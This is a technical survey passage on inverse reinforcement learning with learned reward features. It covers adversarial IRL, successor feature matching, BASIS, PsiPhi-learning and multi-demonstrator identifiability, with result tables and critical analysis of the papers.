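Training a network produces one feature map but doesn't show how many others would have fitted the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) instead puts a probability distribution over the features.

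An ordinary Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar rewards. This assumption fails in Binaryworld, where changing one cell can turn a reward of 1 into −1, while two patterns that differ in eight of the nine cells can both earn 1. Jin and colleagues therefore stack two Gaussian processes. The first maps each state to a position in a latent space, and the second gives similar rewards to states whose positions are close. The latent coordinates serve as φ, although the reward is now a nonlinear function of them.

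Averaging the likelihood over every possible set of latent features is intractable, so the method maximises a lower bound on it. The bound combines the fit to the demonstrations with penalties that discourage elaborate features when there is little data. To make the bound computable, Jin and colleagues fix the features that reach the reward layer at their average values, and they do the same when predicting rewards for new states. The method therefore returns a single reward for each state with no estimate of its uncertainty, and modelling uncertainty mainly helps prevent overfitting.

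On Binaryworld, the ordinary and deep Gaussian processes both did well on their training grids, but the deep one did much better on new grids. In a highway simulation, it also came closest to the best policy and was least likely to speed near police cars. Jin and colleagues did not compare it with the network of Wulfmeier and colleagues, although both groups used the same benchmark.

They also plotted the Binaryworld states in the latent space. States with the same reward formed clusters, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that the method had uncovered how the reward arises. But a collapsed representation, which captures only the reward, would produce the same clusters. Features that had captured the number of blue cells would separate a state with two from a state with eight, even though both earn zero. The plot colours the states by reward, not by count, so it can't show whether the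 features separate them.

### Learning from samples

A robot arm has continuous states, and nobody knows exactly how it will interact with a dish rack. The exact visit counts are then out of reach. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate them from trajectories that the robot actually performs. Their paper uses costs, which are negative rewards. If R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, the gradient becomes

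∇L ≈ (average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − Σ_j v_j ∇R(τ_j)

where the τ_j are sampled trajectories. The weights v_j sum to 1 and are proportional to exp(R(τ_j))/q(τ_j), where q(τ_j) is the probability that the robot's controller produces τ_j. Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the controller produces more often than the maximum entropy model would.

This estimate is poor if the samples miss the trajectories with high reward. The method therefore repeats three steps: the robot performs a few trajectories, the learner updates the reward using all the samples so far, and a reinforcement learning step slightly improves the controller under the new reward. As the controller improves, it produces more of the high-reward samples needed for the next update.

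The reward network has between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and Finn and colleagues found that it needed strong regularisation. One of their penalties favours rewards that change smoothly over time. Another favours rewards that rise steadily during a demonstration, because a person reaching for a goal usually makes steady progress. The latter is sensible for training a controller, but rewarding progress towards a goal is close to adding a shaping term. It therefore pushes the network towards features that measure how well the task is going, which resemble a value function more than a reward.

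Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2 robot with two tasks, putting a plate in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup. They used 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person guided the arm. They had cracked a plate when they tried to write a cost function by hand for the first task. They compared the method with relative entropy IRL, which also works from samples but does not improve the controller that produces them.

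| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | Same, with the learned reward reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The last column gives the success rate when the robot kept the learned reward and trained a new controller for a new target position. For pouring, this worked much less often than continuing to update the reward while training on the new position. Finn and colleagues conclude that the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally, and they point out that one can keep the controller and discard the reward. Discarding the reward is fine for imitation but gives up the main advantage of IRL.

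The pouring result also depended on visual features from a separate network, which was trained to reconstruct camera images. The robot used these features to locate the cup. When Finn and colleagues tried to learn the reward directly from pixels, the method failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

### Separating reward from shaping

Adversarial methods train a classifier instead of estimating visit counts. This classifier, the discriminator D, is a network that outputs the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the learner collects trajectories with its current policy, trains the discriminator to distinguish them from the demonstrations, improves its policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), and repeats.

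Once the learner behaves like the demonstrator, the best discriminator can only guess, so D is 1/2 everywhere and this reward is zero. An ordinary discriminator, such as the one in GAIL, therefore ends training with no usable reward. Adversarial IRL avoids the problem by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

With this form, log D − log(1 − D) equals f − log π(a|s). The −log π(a|s) term is the usual entropy bonus, so the learner does soft reinforcement learning with f as its reward. When D reaches 1/2, f equals log π(a|s), which is the myopic reward that only copies the demonstrator's policy.

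The method therefore restricts f to the form

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

where g and h are separate networks. If actions have certain outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, then log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting g to the true reward and h to the soft value V fits exactly, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g clean.

The two-room example shows this separation. A demonstrator who earns 2 for each step that starts in room 2 goes there 73% of the time when γ is 0.5. The discriminator's f is then −0.31 for going to room 2 and −1.31 for going to room 1, from either room. The difference of 1 must come from γh(s'), so h is 2 higher in room 2. Since f does not depend on the starting room, g must cancel the −h(s) term, so g is also 2 higher in room 2, which matches the true reward up to a constant.

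The separation works only in what the paper calls decomposable environments, where the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state determines each function up to a constant. The example qualifies because each room can lead to itself or to the other room. The paper proves that, under this condition, if the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour remains correct under any dynamics.

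If the reward depends on the action, g will be wrong even though the fit is perfect. A demonstrator who earns 1 for entering room 2 produces the same f, so adversarial IRL again assigns a reward of 2 to being in room 2. If outcomes are uncertain, the restricted form generally cannot match log π, because the demonstrator's action probabilities depend on the average of V over possible outcomes, but f contains h for the one outcome that occurred.

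This division of labour helps feature learning because the network for g no longer has to represent the demonstrator's prospects as well as the reward. But it does not address mixing or collapse in the hidden layers of g.

### What replaced these methods

Adversarial IRL has proved hard to train. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* because it kept performing poorly despite extensive tuning, and they note that others had the same trouble. *f-IRL* (2020) reaches the same goal without the split into g and h. It fits a state-only reward so that the learner's distribution over states matches the demonstrator's, with the same guarantee of recovering the reward up to a constant in decomposable environments.

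Other successors aim for speed. IQ-Learn estimates the soft value Q directly and computes the reward from it afterwards, but Zhang and colleagues consider the resulting reward inaccurate. Maximum likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) keeps the visit-gap gradient, estimated from samples, and alternates small policy updates with small reward updates. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on MuJoCo's walking robots, with a single demonstration for each:

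| Robot | GAIL | f-IRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,758 | 2,994 | 3,546 | 3,263 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,255 | 4,650 | 5,043 | 5,075 | 5,098 |
| Walker2d | 1,023 | 4,483 | 5,134 | 5,182 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,108 | 4,854 | 4,363 | 4,920 | 5,926 |

ML-IRL scores highest on three of the four robots, though by small margins, and IQ-Learn does better on Hopper. Some of the IQ-Learn scores come from its original paper, not from new runs. Still, scores have improved considerably since GAIL. All the scores measure how well the learner performs on the robot it learned from, so they provide no evidence about the features.

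Much of the field has moved to imitating behaviour without a reward. Of the 31 papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review, five are on IRL. The methods in the four IRL papers published since 2020 all learn from fixed recordings, without acting in the environment during training.

### A convergence theorem, and what it assumes

Because a neural network's likelihood can have many peaks, training might stop at a poor one. Zhang and colleagues claim the first guarantee that a fast version of neural IRL finds the best reward. Their theorem concerns a network with m hidden units:

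r(x) = (1/m) Σ_j b_j max(0, θ_j·x)

The output weights b_j are random signs that never change, so training adjusts only the θ_j. A second network of the same kind estimates Q. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Sample one transition and adjust the Q network slightly towards the current reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state.
2. Set the policy proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one demonstration and one trajectory from the policy, and move the θ_j along the difference between their reward gradients.

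According to the theorem, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood falls below ε after order ε⁻⁸ iterations, apart from an error that vanishes as the network gets wider. For ε = 0.1, this is around 100 million iterations, up to a constant factor. A variant that makes more Q updates between reward updates looks slower, but by these bounds it needs the same order of Q updates, ε⁻⁸, and only order ε⁻⁴ reward updates.

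The theorem assumes that under any policy the distribution of states quickly stops depending on the starting state, that updates to Q converge to a single solution, and that inputs are not concentrated where hidden units switch on or off. It also assumes a one-to-one encoding x of states and actions. This requirement is mild because the raw state usually works after rescaling, but the input must already contain everything relevant.

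A more serious limit is that the proof does not explain how the network learns features. It approximates the network by freezing each hidden unit's on-off pattern at its random starting values. The reward then becomes a weighted sum of fixed features, with the θ_j as weights in place of w. Each unit contributes one block of features, equal to the input x where the unit was initially on and zero elsewhere. This is classical IRL with a very long list of random features, all chosen before the first demonstration, which is why the proof can rule out false peaks.

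It is also unclear whether the approximation holds once the network learns something substantial. By Zhang and colleagues' bound, moving the parameters a distance ℓ changes any reward by at most ℓ/√m. Changing a reward by 1 therefore takes a total movement of at least √m, or about 1 per hidden unit, which is as large as the unit's starting weights. Movements of that size would switch many units on or off. The linearised network in the appendix would allow much smaller movements because it divides by √m, but the algorithm divides by m.

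The proof of the ε⁻⁸ rate also appears to contain an error. It bounds the fall in squared distance to a target by the squared length of the step taken. But a step of length 1 from distance 2 to distance 1 lowers the squared distance by 3, which exceeds the claimed bound of 1. As a result, the bound on how closely Q tracks the reward does not depend on how fast the reward changes, which is implausible. The rate needs a corrected proof before anyone relies on it.

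Zhang and colleagues add a corollary about limited data, which they describe as recovering the true reward. It requires at least

2 ln(2/δ) / (ε² m² (1−γ)²)

demonstrations to come within ε of the true reward's log-likelihood with probability 1 − δ. This number falls as the network widens. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, it is about 7 for 1,000 hidden units and less than one for 10,000, so it cannot be a realistic guide to how much data a learner needs. Even a correct bound of this kind would concern the likelihood and not the reward itself, which shaping leaves undetermined.

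## Does it help to learn features from the environment as well as from the demonstrator?

Demonstrations give a reward network only one number per state, the visit gap, which is very little to learn features from. The learner's own experience provides much more. Each time the coffee robot moves its arm, it observes the full new state, and it can collect millions of such steps without any demonstrations.

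Steps taken in the environment without the demonstrator show which parts of the state change, which parts the robot can control, and which parts predict what happens later, but not what the demonstrator wants. A network that learns to predict these things must compute features of the state to do so. If the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of those features, the demonstrations are needed only to determine the weights.

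### Learning successor features

Most methods of this kind use successor features ψ, the expected discounted sums of future features, because the value of an action is then simply w·ψ(s,a). The learner can estimate ψ without knowing any reward. After each step, it moves ψ(s,a) slightly towards

φ(s,a) + γψ(s',a')

where s' is the state it reached and a' is the action its policy takes there. This is temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction using the prediction made one step later. It needs only single steps, not complete trajectories.

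In the two-room example, with γ = 0.5, consider a policy that always goes to room 2. The features are E (entering room 2) and C (changing rooms). Going from room 1 to room 2 has ψ = (2, 1), because the policy enters room 2 at every step but changes rooms only once. Staying in room 1 for one more step has ψ = (1, 0.5), because the same events happen one step later and are discounted by half. With weights of 3 and −1, going has a value of 5 and staying has a value of 2.5. For someone who only dislikes changing rooms, with weights of 0 and −1, the values are −1 for going and −0.5 for staying, so staying is better.

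The same ψ therefore evaluates both goals without further learning, but only for one policy. The −0.5 for staying applies to an agent that changes rooms at the next step, and an agent that never left room 1 would get 0. If the policy changes, the learner has to update ψ.

### Successor feature matching

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use successor features to imitate a demonstrator whose actions the learner never sees. The learner acts in the environment, stores its transitions, and repeats four steps:

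1. Improve φ with an auxiliary loss, such as the error in predicting the next state.
2. Improve ψ for the current policy by temporal-difference learning.
3. Set w to the demonstrator's discounted feature sum minus the learner's.
4. Change the policy so that it favours actions with a higher value of w·ψ(s,a).

The third step replaces the search for a reward. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one that most favours the demonstrator over the learner has the same direction as the demonstrator's feature sum minus the learner's. Abbeel and Ng also looked for the weights that most favour the demonstrator, but they compared the demonstrator with every policy found so far. Comparing it with only the current policy gives a formula for the weights, so the learner needs no inner optimisation or discriminator. The fourth step then amounts to gradient descent on the squared gap between the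 two feature sums.

The demonstrator's feature sum comes directly from the recorded states. The learner's own sum is harder to estimate, because few stored transitions begin at a starting state. Jain and colleagues get around this with an identity that uses transitions from anywhere in a trajectory:

μ(π) = E[ψ(s,a) − γψ(s',a')] / (1 − γ)

If each transition is weighted by its discount, neighbouring terms cancel and only the starting state remains. A learner that samples transitions uniformly from 1,000-step episodes does not weight them this way. With γ = 0.99, the starting state has only about 10% of the weight, and the result is closer to an average of ψ over all visited states. Jain and colleagues do not discuss this difference, but the method still imitates well.

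The tests used 10 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots that run, walk, jump or stand. For each task, the learner received a single demonstration from a trained agent, with no actions, and took a million steps of its own. Each result is an average over 10 random seeds. The learner's mean normalised return was 16% higher than that of the best competing method. The competitors included adversarial methods that were also given only states, as well as behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, which were given the demonstrator's actions.

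Successor feature matching had the highest average score on six of the ten tasks. It was also less sensitive to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. With a weaker algorithm, its average score fell from 810 to 793, while the scores of the two adversarial methods tested the same way fell from 676 to 562 and from 624 to 420.

IQ-Learn's results call for more caution. From a single demonstration in each case, it scored about 25 out of 1,000 on making the two-legged Walker walk but nearly matched the demonstrator on a similar robot in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The simulators and tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that settings matter a lot.

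### Six ways to obtain the features

Jain and colleagues also compared six sources of φ, each with 128 features:

| Source of φ | What the features must support |
|---|---|
| Random | Nothing, since the network keeps its random starting weights |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructing the current state |
| Inverse dynamics | Working out which action led from one state to the next |
| Forward dynamics | Predicting the next state from the features and the action |
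| Temporal distance | Estimating how many steps separate two states |
| Adversarial | Distinguishing the learner's states from the demonstrator's |

Only the adversarial features use the demonstration. The other five come entirely from the learner's experience or from chance. These are the average scores, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Task | Random | Auto-encoder | Inverse dynamics | Forward dynamics | Temporal distance | Adversarial |
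|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 484 | 586 | 622 | 649 | 418 | 374 |
| Cheetah, walk | 824 | 938 | 908 | 945 | 945 | 813 |
| Quadruped, jump | 744 | 678 | 151 | 799 | 102 | 680 |
| Quadruped, run | 357 | 493 | 118 | 672 | 312 | 737 |
| Quadruped, stand | 914 | 895 | 222 | 942 | 259 | 858 |
| Quadruped, walk | 403 | 490 | 129 | 760 | 166 | 849 |
| Walker, flip | 342 | 766 | 913 | 857 | 772 | 565 |
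| Walker, run | 507 | 632 | 590 | 654 | 616 | 621 |
| Walker, stand | 716 | 836 | 961 | 909 | 935 | 964 |
| Walker, walk | 244 | 753 | 936 | 917 | 822 | 850 |
| Average | 553 | 707 | 555 | 810 | 534 | 731 |

Forward dynamics did best overall and had the highest score on five tasks, one of them by less than a point. Its main advantage is that it never failed badly. Inverse dynamics did slightly better on three of the four Walker tasks but failed badly on the Quadruped. Jain and colleagues attribute this to inverse dynamics being hard to learn for that robot, as earlier work had also found. They suspect that temporal distances are hard to learn while the learner's own behaviour keeps changing the data.

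Adversarial features came second on average and first on three tasks, but they needed extra techniques to keep training stable. On these robots, then, features learned from the environment alone were at least as useful as features learned by comparison with the demonstrator. The experiment did not test whether combining the two kinds of loss would help.

Random features scored 914 on making the Quadruped stand and 744 on making it jump, both higher than the scores for adversarial features. Random features can work because they only have to detect when the learner's states differ from the demonstrator's. A random network computes 128 different functions of the state, and a learner that matches the demonstrator's average on all of them has few ways left to behave differently. Good imitation with a set of features is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator cares about any of them.

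### Imitation without a reward to keep

The rule for w makes training simple, but it leaves no reward to reuse. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the gap between their feature sums is zero, so w is zero too. Jain and colleagues present the method as needing no explicit reward and do not claim to recover one.

In the example of the three coffee routes, maximum entropy IRL adds a fraction of each gap to its weights, so its weight for crossing the laptop has reached −4.16 by the time the gap disappears. Successor feature matching instead uses the current gap as the weights, so its penalty for crossing the laptop starts at 0.23 and shrinks as the robot learns to avoid the laptop.

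In practice the match is never exact, so w does not quite reach zero. Its final value reflects the learner's remaining errors rather than the demonstrator's preferences, and rescaling w to a fixed length would only magnify those errors.

The features remain available, and a learner could apply ordinary maximum entropy IRL to them afterwards. This would give a reusable reward, provided the true reward lies in the features' span. Jain and colleagues propose that it does, because the features distinguish many behaviours. Their results are consistent with this, but the results with random features show that imitation can be good even when the true reward lies outside the span.

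### Learning features from other tasks

Another option is to learn the features from tasks whose rewards the learner can observe. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, call their version BASIS. Before seeing any demonstration, the agent practises K tasks in the same environment. It learns one feature map for all of them and a separate weight vector for each, so that

r_k(s,a) ≈ w_k·φ(s,a) for k = 1, …, K

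The agent also learns ψ and uses it to act. When demonstrations of a new task arrive, the agent freezes φ and sets w to the average of the K weight vectors. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions likely under a policy proportional to exp(w·ψ(s,a)), while a second loss keeps ψ consistent with φ.

Pre-training addresses two of the ambiguities. If the practice tasks have truly different rewards, one shared feature can't explain them all, so collapse is less likely. Fixing φ in advance also rules out most potential shaping, as it does when a person supplies the features.

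The first argument may not hold, however, because the network that computes φ also receives the current task's number as an input during pre-training. It could therefore compute different features for each task instead of sharing them across tasks. During IRL, zeros replace the task number.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in three environments. In Fruit-Picking, a small grid world, the agent practised collecting one colour of fruit at a time. The demonstrator then showed a new preference of 80% for red fruit, 20% for orange and none for green. The other two environments were a highway and a roundabout. On the highway, the agent practised 10 driving styles that differed in speed, following distance and lane, and the demonstrator showed a new combination.

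BASIS came closer to the demonstrator's return than the other methods in all three environments, and it surpassed their final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. In Fruit-Picking, though, its return was still 15 below the demonstrator's 40 even after 10,000 demonstrations. On the highway, it kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn.

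BASIS's reward estimates were more impressive. In Fruit-Picking they were more accurate after 100 demonstrations than the other methods' estimates were after 1,000, and on the highway a single demonstration was enough to beat the others. However, accuracy was measured by squared error against the true reward, which favours BASIS. Shaping can change the rewards without changing the optimal behaviour, so a method that learns only from demonstrations can explain the behaviour perfectly and still have a large error. BASIS was also trained on real rewards from the same environment, so it can learn their conventions.

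Two ablations tested successor features and pre-training separately. Without pre-training, the method did worse, but it still matched or beat the competing methods in Fruit-Picking and on the highway. It did poorly in the more complex roundabout, where a version with pre-training but no successor features beat two of the three competitors. Pre-training on other tasks therefore seems to matter most when the environment is hard.

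The main limitation, which Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody must design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrator's goal. The experiment used an 80–20 preference between red and orange, which is a mixture of rewards that the agent had already practised. It therefore shows that BASIS can find new weights quickly, but not that it can discover a new feature.

### Combining the agent's own rewards with demonstrations

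An earlier method, PsiPhi-learning (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021), learns from demonstrations and from the agent's own rewards at the same time. The agent pursues its own task while it watches others pursue theirs, as a self-driving car might watch the cars around it. It sees the others' actions but not their rewards.

The method gives demonstrator k its own weights w_k and successor features ψ_k, and fits them so that exp(w_k·ψ_k(s,a)) predicts the demonstrator's actions. It then finds the features that would produce those successor features:

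φ(s,a) ≈ ψ_k(s,a) − γψ_k(s',a')

Filos and colleagues call their procedure inverse temporal-difference learning because it computes φ from ψ, whereas ordinary temporal-difference learning computes ψ from φ. All the demonstrators share one φ, and the agent's own rewards must also fit the form w·φ, so the agent's experience helps to train the features that explain the demonstrators' behavior.

This procedure does not remove potential shaping, and Filos and colleagues state accordingly that the features they recover are correct only up to shaping.

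One experiment compared learning with and without experience in the environment. Agents were trained to drive through a roundabout, and each method learned from 80% of their recorded behaviour, then predicted the actions in the rest. Behavioural cloning predicted little more than 80% of those actions correctly, and inverse temporal-difference learning without its own experience did about the same. When the learner also practised tasks of its own, accuracy rose to about 95%.

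That is a large gain, but practice supplied both observations of the environment and labelled rewards, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two improved the features.

Filos and colleagues also tested the rewards learned from demonstrations alone by training new agents on them. The scores below are averages over three runs, scaled so that an agent trained on the true reward scores 1.0. SQIL is an imitation method that rewards the learner for repeating demonstrated actions. FruitBot is a video game that the agent sees as pixels.

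| Environment | Behavioural cloning | SQIL | GAIL | Inverse temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CoinGrid | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FruitBot | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The learned rewards worked well in the roundabout and moderately well in CoinGrid, a grid world with coloured coins. In FruitBot, all the methods reached only about a third of the possible score, though the other three methods were given the task that each demonstration came from.

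In CoinGrid, the first three learned features responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins. Demonstrations alone cannot favour such readable features over mixtures of them, but the method also includes a penalty that favours sparse weights. The penalty had little effect on performance.

Separating features from weights also let the agent adapt quickly to a new goal. In CoinGrid, one new task made both red and green coins undesirable. The agent scored −0.4 at first, but after one episode with the new rewards it estimated new weights by least squares and scored the maximum of 1.0. SQIL needed up to 100 episodes. The agent had seen these coins before, so it only had to learn how to value them.

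### Pre-training without any rewards

BASIS needs rewards for its practice tasks, whereas behaviour foundation models learn policies for many rewards in advance from recorded transitions alone. Such a model learns a feature map φ and, for each vector z, a policy π_z that is nearly optimal for the reward z·φ(s). It can also learn successor features for each policy.

This moves the most computationally demanding part of IRL, finding a policy for each candidate reward, to before the demonstrations arrive. The model already has a policy for each z, so a learner could search for the z whose policy makes the demonstrated actions most likely. Unlike the w in successor feature matching, this z does not shrink toward zero when the match is good, and the learner can keep z·φ as a reward.

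Pirotta and colleagues showed in 2023 that such models can imitate new behaviours from a few demonstrations. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, cite later work that adjusted z with further training and improved on the initial performance by 10–40%. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) notes that a leading version, the forward-backward model, can take a single demonstration as its task description, but that it had until then been shown to work only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion.

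Pre-training takes a moderate amount of compute at this scale. It took about 14 hours on one graphics card in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), which studies imitation from fixed recordings when the dynamics change. These models are naturally vulnerable to such changes because their policies and successor features both depend on the dynamics of the recordings.

These models also depend on the span of φ, and Jajoo and colleagues found that a simple way of learning φ can shrink it. They trained a network to predict the features of the next state from those of the current one. One way to do this perfectly is to make every feature zero everywhere. Standard precautions prevented a complete collapse of this kind, but the feature vectors of different states still became more alike during training. This matters because, for any two states x and y,

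|w·φ(x) − w·φ(y)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖

When two states have nearly the same features, the model can only give them clearly different rewards by using very large weights.

To fix this, they add a penalty that pushes the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ towards the identity matrix, so that the features vary independently. Even a small penalty stopped the states from becoming more alike. With the penalty, their method matched or exceeded more complex ways of learning φ, and it still worked on recordings with poor coverage, where the earlier methods did badly.

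The forward-dynamics features of Jain and colleagues are less exposed to this problem. Their network predicts the next state itself, not its features, so making φ constant would not make its predictions accurate.

### Learning the dynamics from the demonstrator

Demonstrations can also provide information about the environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) consider a learner that has no simulator and cannot act in the environment. It sees only the demonstrator's transitions, which cover the actions the demonstrator preferred.

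Their idea is that a choice reflects what the demonstrator knows about the alternatives. If a hiker walks around a forest, the forest may be hard to cross, even if no recording shows anybody trying. They therefore estimate the reward weights and the dynamics together, by maximising

Σ log π(a|s) + log P(s'|s,a)

over all the demonstrated steps. The first term depends on the weights and on what the demonstrator believes about the dynamics, while the second depends on the real dynamics. The two sets of dynamics can differ in principle, but the experiments assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct.

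Herman and colleagues tested joint estimation of the reward and dynamics on a grid laid over a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in the forest. The reward had two given features, image brightness and an indicator for the goal. Joint estimation recovered the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy more accurately than methods that estimated the dynamics first, especially with few demonstrations. Its learned reward and dynamics also predicted behaviour better when applied to a second satellite image.

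This works only because the features are given. A demonstrator might avoid the forest because it is hard to cross or because they dislike it, and the two given features limit how much of this avoidance dislike can explain. If the features are unrestricted, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that fits the observed choices exactly for any dynamics the learner assumes, so the choices contain no information about the dynamics. A learner that builds its own features must therefore estimate the dynamics from observed transitions, which is another reason to let it gather experience.

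### What predictive features can leave out

The main risk of learning features from the environment is that they may omit what the demonstrator cares about. The severity of this risk depends on the loss. If the laptop stays still during each trip, the arm's positions before and after a movement are enough to infer the action. A network trained on inverse dynamics could therefore discard the laptop's position, and no choice of reward weights could recover it.

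Predicting the entire next state is safer, since the laptop's position is part of that state. But the network might store only the coordinates of the hand and the laptop, not the distance between them, which a linear reward needs. With camera images, a small object may contribute so little to the prediction error that the network doesn't learn to represent it.

The evidence for this risk is indirect. Jajoo and colleagues show that a predictive loss can reduce the range of rewards the features can express, but their remedy makes the features diverse without guaranteeing that they are relevant. The poor results of inverse dynamics on the Quadruped may be due as much to difficulty in training as to missing information.

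The favourable results come from tests in which the risk was small. In the DeepMind Control tasks, the reward depends on the robot's own motion, such as its speed or posture, and any good model of the dynamics has to represent that motion. The colour of a fruit or a coin is closer to the laptop problem, because it matters to the demonstrator but hardly affects how the agent moves. BASIS learned about colour from the rewards of its practice tasks, and PsiPhi-learning learned about it from demonstrators who preferred different coins, so neither had to learn about it by predicting the environment.

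Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether to keep training φ once the demonstrations arrive. It made almost no difference in the highway task, but the demonstrator there cared about speed and following distance, which the practice tasks had already covered. A harder test would have been a demonstrator who slowed down near schools, on a map where schools do not affect how the car moves.

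## What do several demonstrators with different goals reveal?

Features that a learner misses while practising on its own may still show up in other people's behaviour. One demonstrator reveals only one weighted sum of the features, but if a second weights the same features in different proportions, the learner can start to separate them by comparing the two sums.

### How many features behaviour can fix

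Suppose that K demonstrators act in the same environment and that demonstrator i has the reward w_i·φ(s,a), with the same d features for everyone. Stacking their rewards gives

R = WΦ

Here R has a row for each demonstrator and a column for each pair of state and action. W contains the weights, one row per demonstrator, and Φ contains the features, one per row. If W has rank d, which takes at least d demonstrators, some matrix M satisfies MW = I, and therefore

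Φ = MR

Every feature is then a weighted sum of the demonstrators' rewards. The learner cannot compute M without knowing W, so it still cannot distinguish the original features from mixtures of them. But the rewards now determine the span of the features, and a single feature can no longer replace the whole list.

The learner observes choices, though, not rewards. The formula of Cao and colleagues, rearranged, gives

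log π_i(a|s) = r_i(s,a) − (V_i(s) − γE[V_i(s')])

so the learner knows each row of R only up to a shaping term. Since the demonstrators share the same dynamics and discount, a weighted sum of their shaping terms is again a shaping term. Applying M to the log-probabilities therefore gives the features, each with some shaping term subtracted. The demonstrators' behaviour fixes the span of the features up to shaping, and the features themselves up to shaping and mixing. This is a deduction from the formula, not a theorem that Cao and colleagues state.

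In the two-room example with γ = 0.5, suppose one demonstrator has the reward 3E − C and the other has −C. In the usual order of transitions, their log-probabilities are (−2.55, −0.08, −4.48, −0.01) and (−0.31, −1.31, −1.31, −0.31). The difference is (−2.23, 1.23, −3.16, 0.30), which has no obvious pattern. Adding the shaping term with h = (4.47, 5.40) gives (0, 3, 0, 3), which is 3E.

A learner cannot detect a feature that is itself a shaping term, such as (0, 1, −2, −1) at γ = 0.5, however many demonstrators it observes in that environment. If a hundred people carrying coffee each gave a different weight to "progress towards the goal", defined as a shaping term, they would all behave as if they gave it no weight. The learner could detect such a feature by observing each demonstrator in two environments that meet the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. Only mixing and a constant would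 then remain undetermined.

The number of demonstrators matters less than how much their goals differ. Ten people who all mind the laptop exactly twice as much as the phone together reveal only one direction. Nearly identical goals are almost as bad. If the second demonstrator in the two rooms had the reward 3E − 0.9C, the difference between the two rewards would be 0.1C, and recovering C from it would multiply every estimation error by ten.

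*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) quantifies this for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards and shaping does not arise. The learner is given a long list of features and looks for a few combinations of them that explain the rewards of many tasks. It estimates these combinations from the main directions in which the tasks' rewards vary with the features, then fits each task's weights by least squares. The number of samples required for the paper's guarantee grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the weight matrix. This value is close to zero when the tasks barely differ in some direction.

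Guo and Moothedath tested the method on 100 simulated tasks with 100 features, where two combinations of the features determined all the rewards. They gave half of the actions the same uninformative feature vector. An agent that explored at random estimated the rewards poorly. One that planned its exploration did much better, but a learner that only watches demonstrators cannot plan what they explore.

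Sharing also constrains the features only if there are more demonstrators than features. Otherwise the learner can give each of the K demonstrators its own feature, equal to that demonstrator's reward or even to the log-probabilities of its actions. This is the same collapse that can occur with a single demonstrator, repeated for each one.

### Filling in what a demonstrator never shows

Pooling demonstrations can also help when each demonstrator covers only part of the environment. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that closes a train line. A planner would like to predict which new routes commuters will choose, but commuters differ in how much they mind cost, delay and crowding, and each has used only a small part of the network.

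The method works with logits. An action's logit is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a fixed reference action. Suppose one demonstrator's logit for making a detour is 2 near a laptop and 4 near a phone. Another's is 1 near the laptop but unknown near the phone, because this person never carries coffee past it. If both people's logits are multiples of a single pattern, the missing logit must be 2. With several patterns, finding the missing logits becomes a matrix completion problem, like predicting missing film ratings from the ratings people gave.

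The method has three steps:

1. Fit a few basis functions, shared by everyone, and a set of loadings for each demonstrator, so that the loadings times the basis functions give logits that make the recorded actions likely. A penalty on the size of both favours few patterns.
2. Convert each basis function into a reward, using the regression step of the classify-then-regress method for one demonstrator.
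3. Combine these basis rewards with each demonstrator's loadings.

The second step takes the most computation, and the amount depends on the number of basis functions, not the number of demonstrators. To recover the rewards, the learner needs only recorded transitions labelled with the person who made them, without a list of features or a simulator. Planning in a new environment also requires that environment's dynamics.

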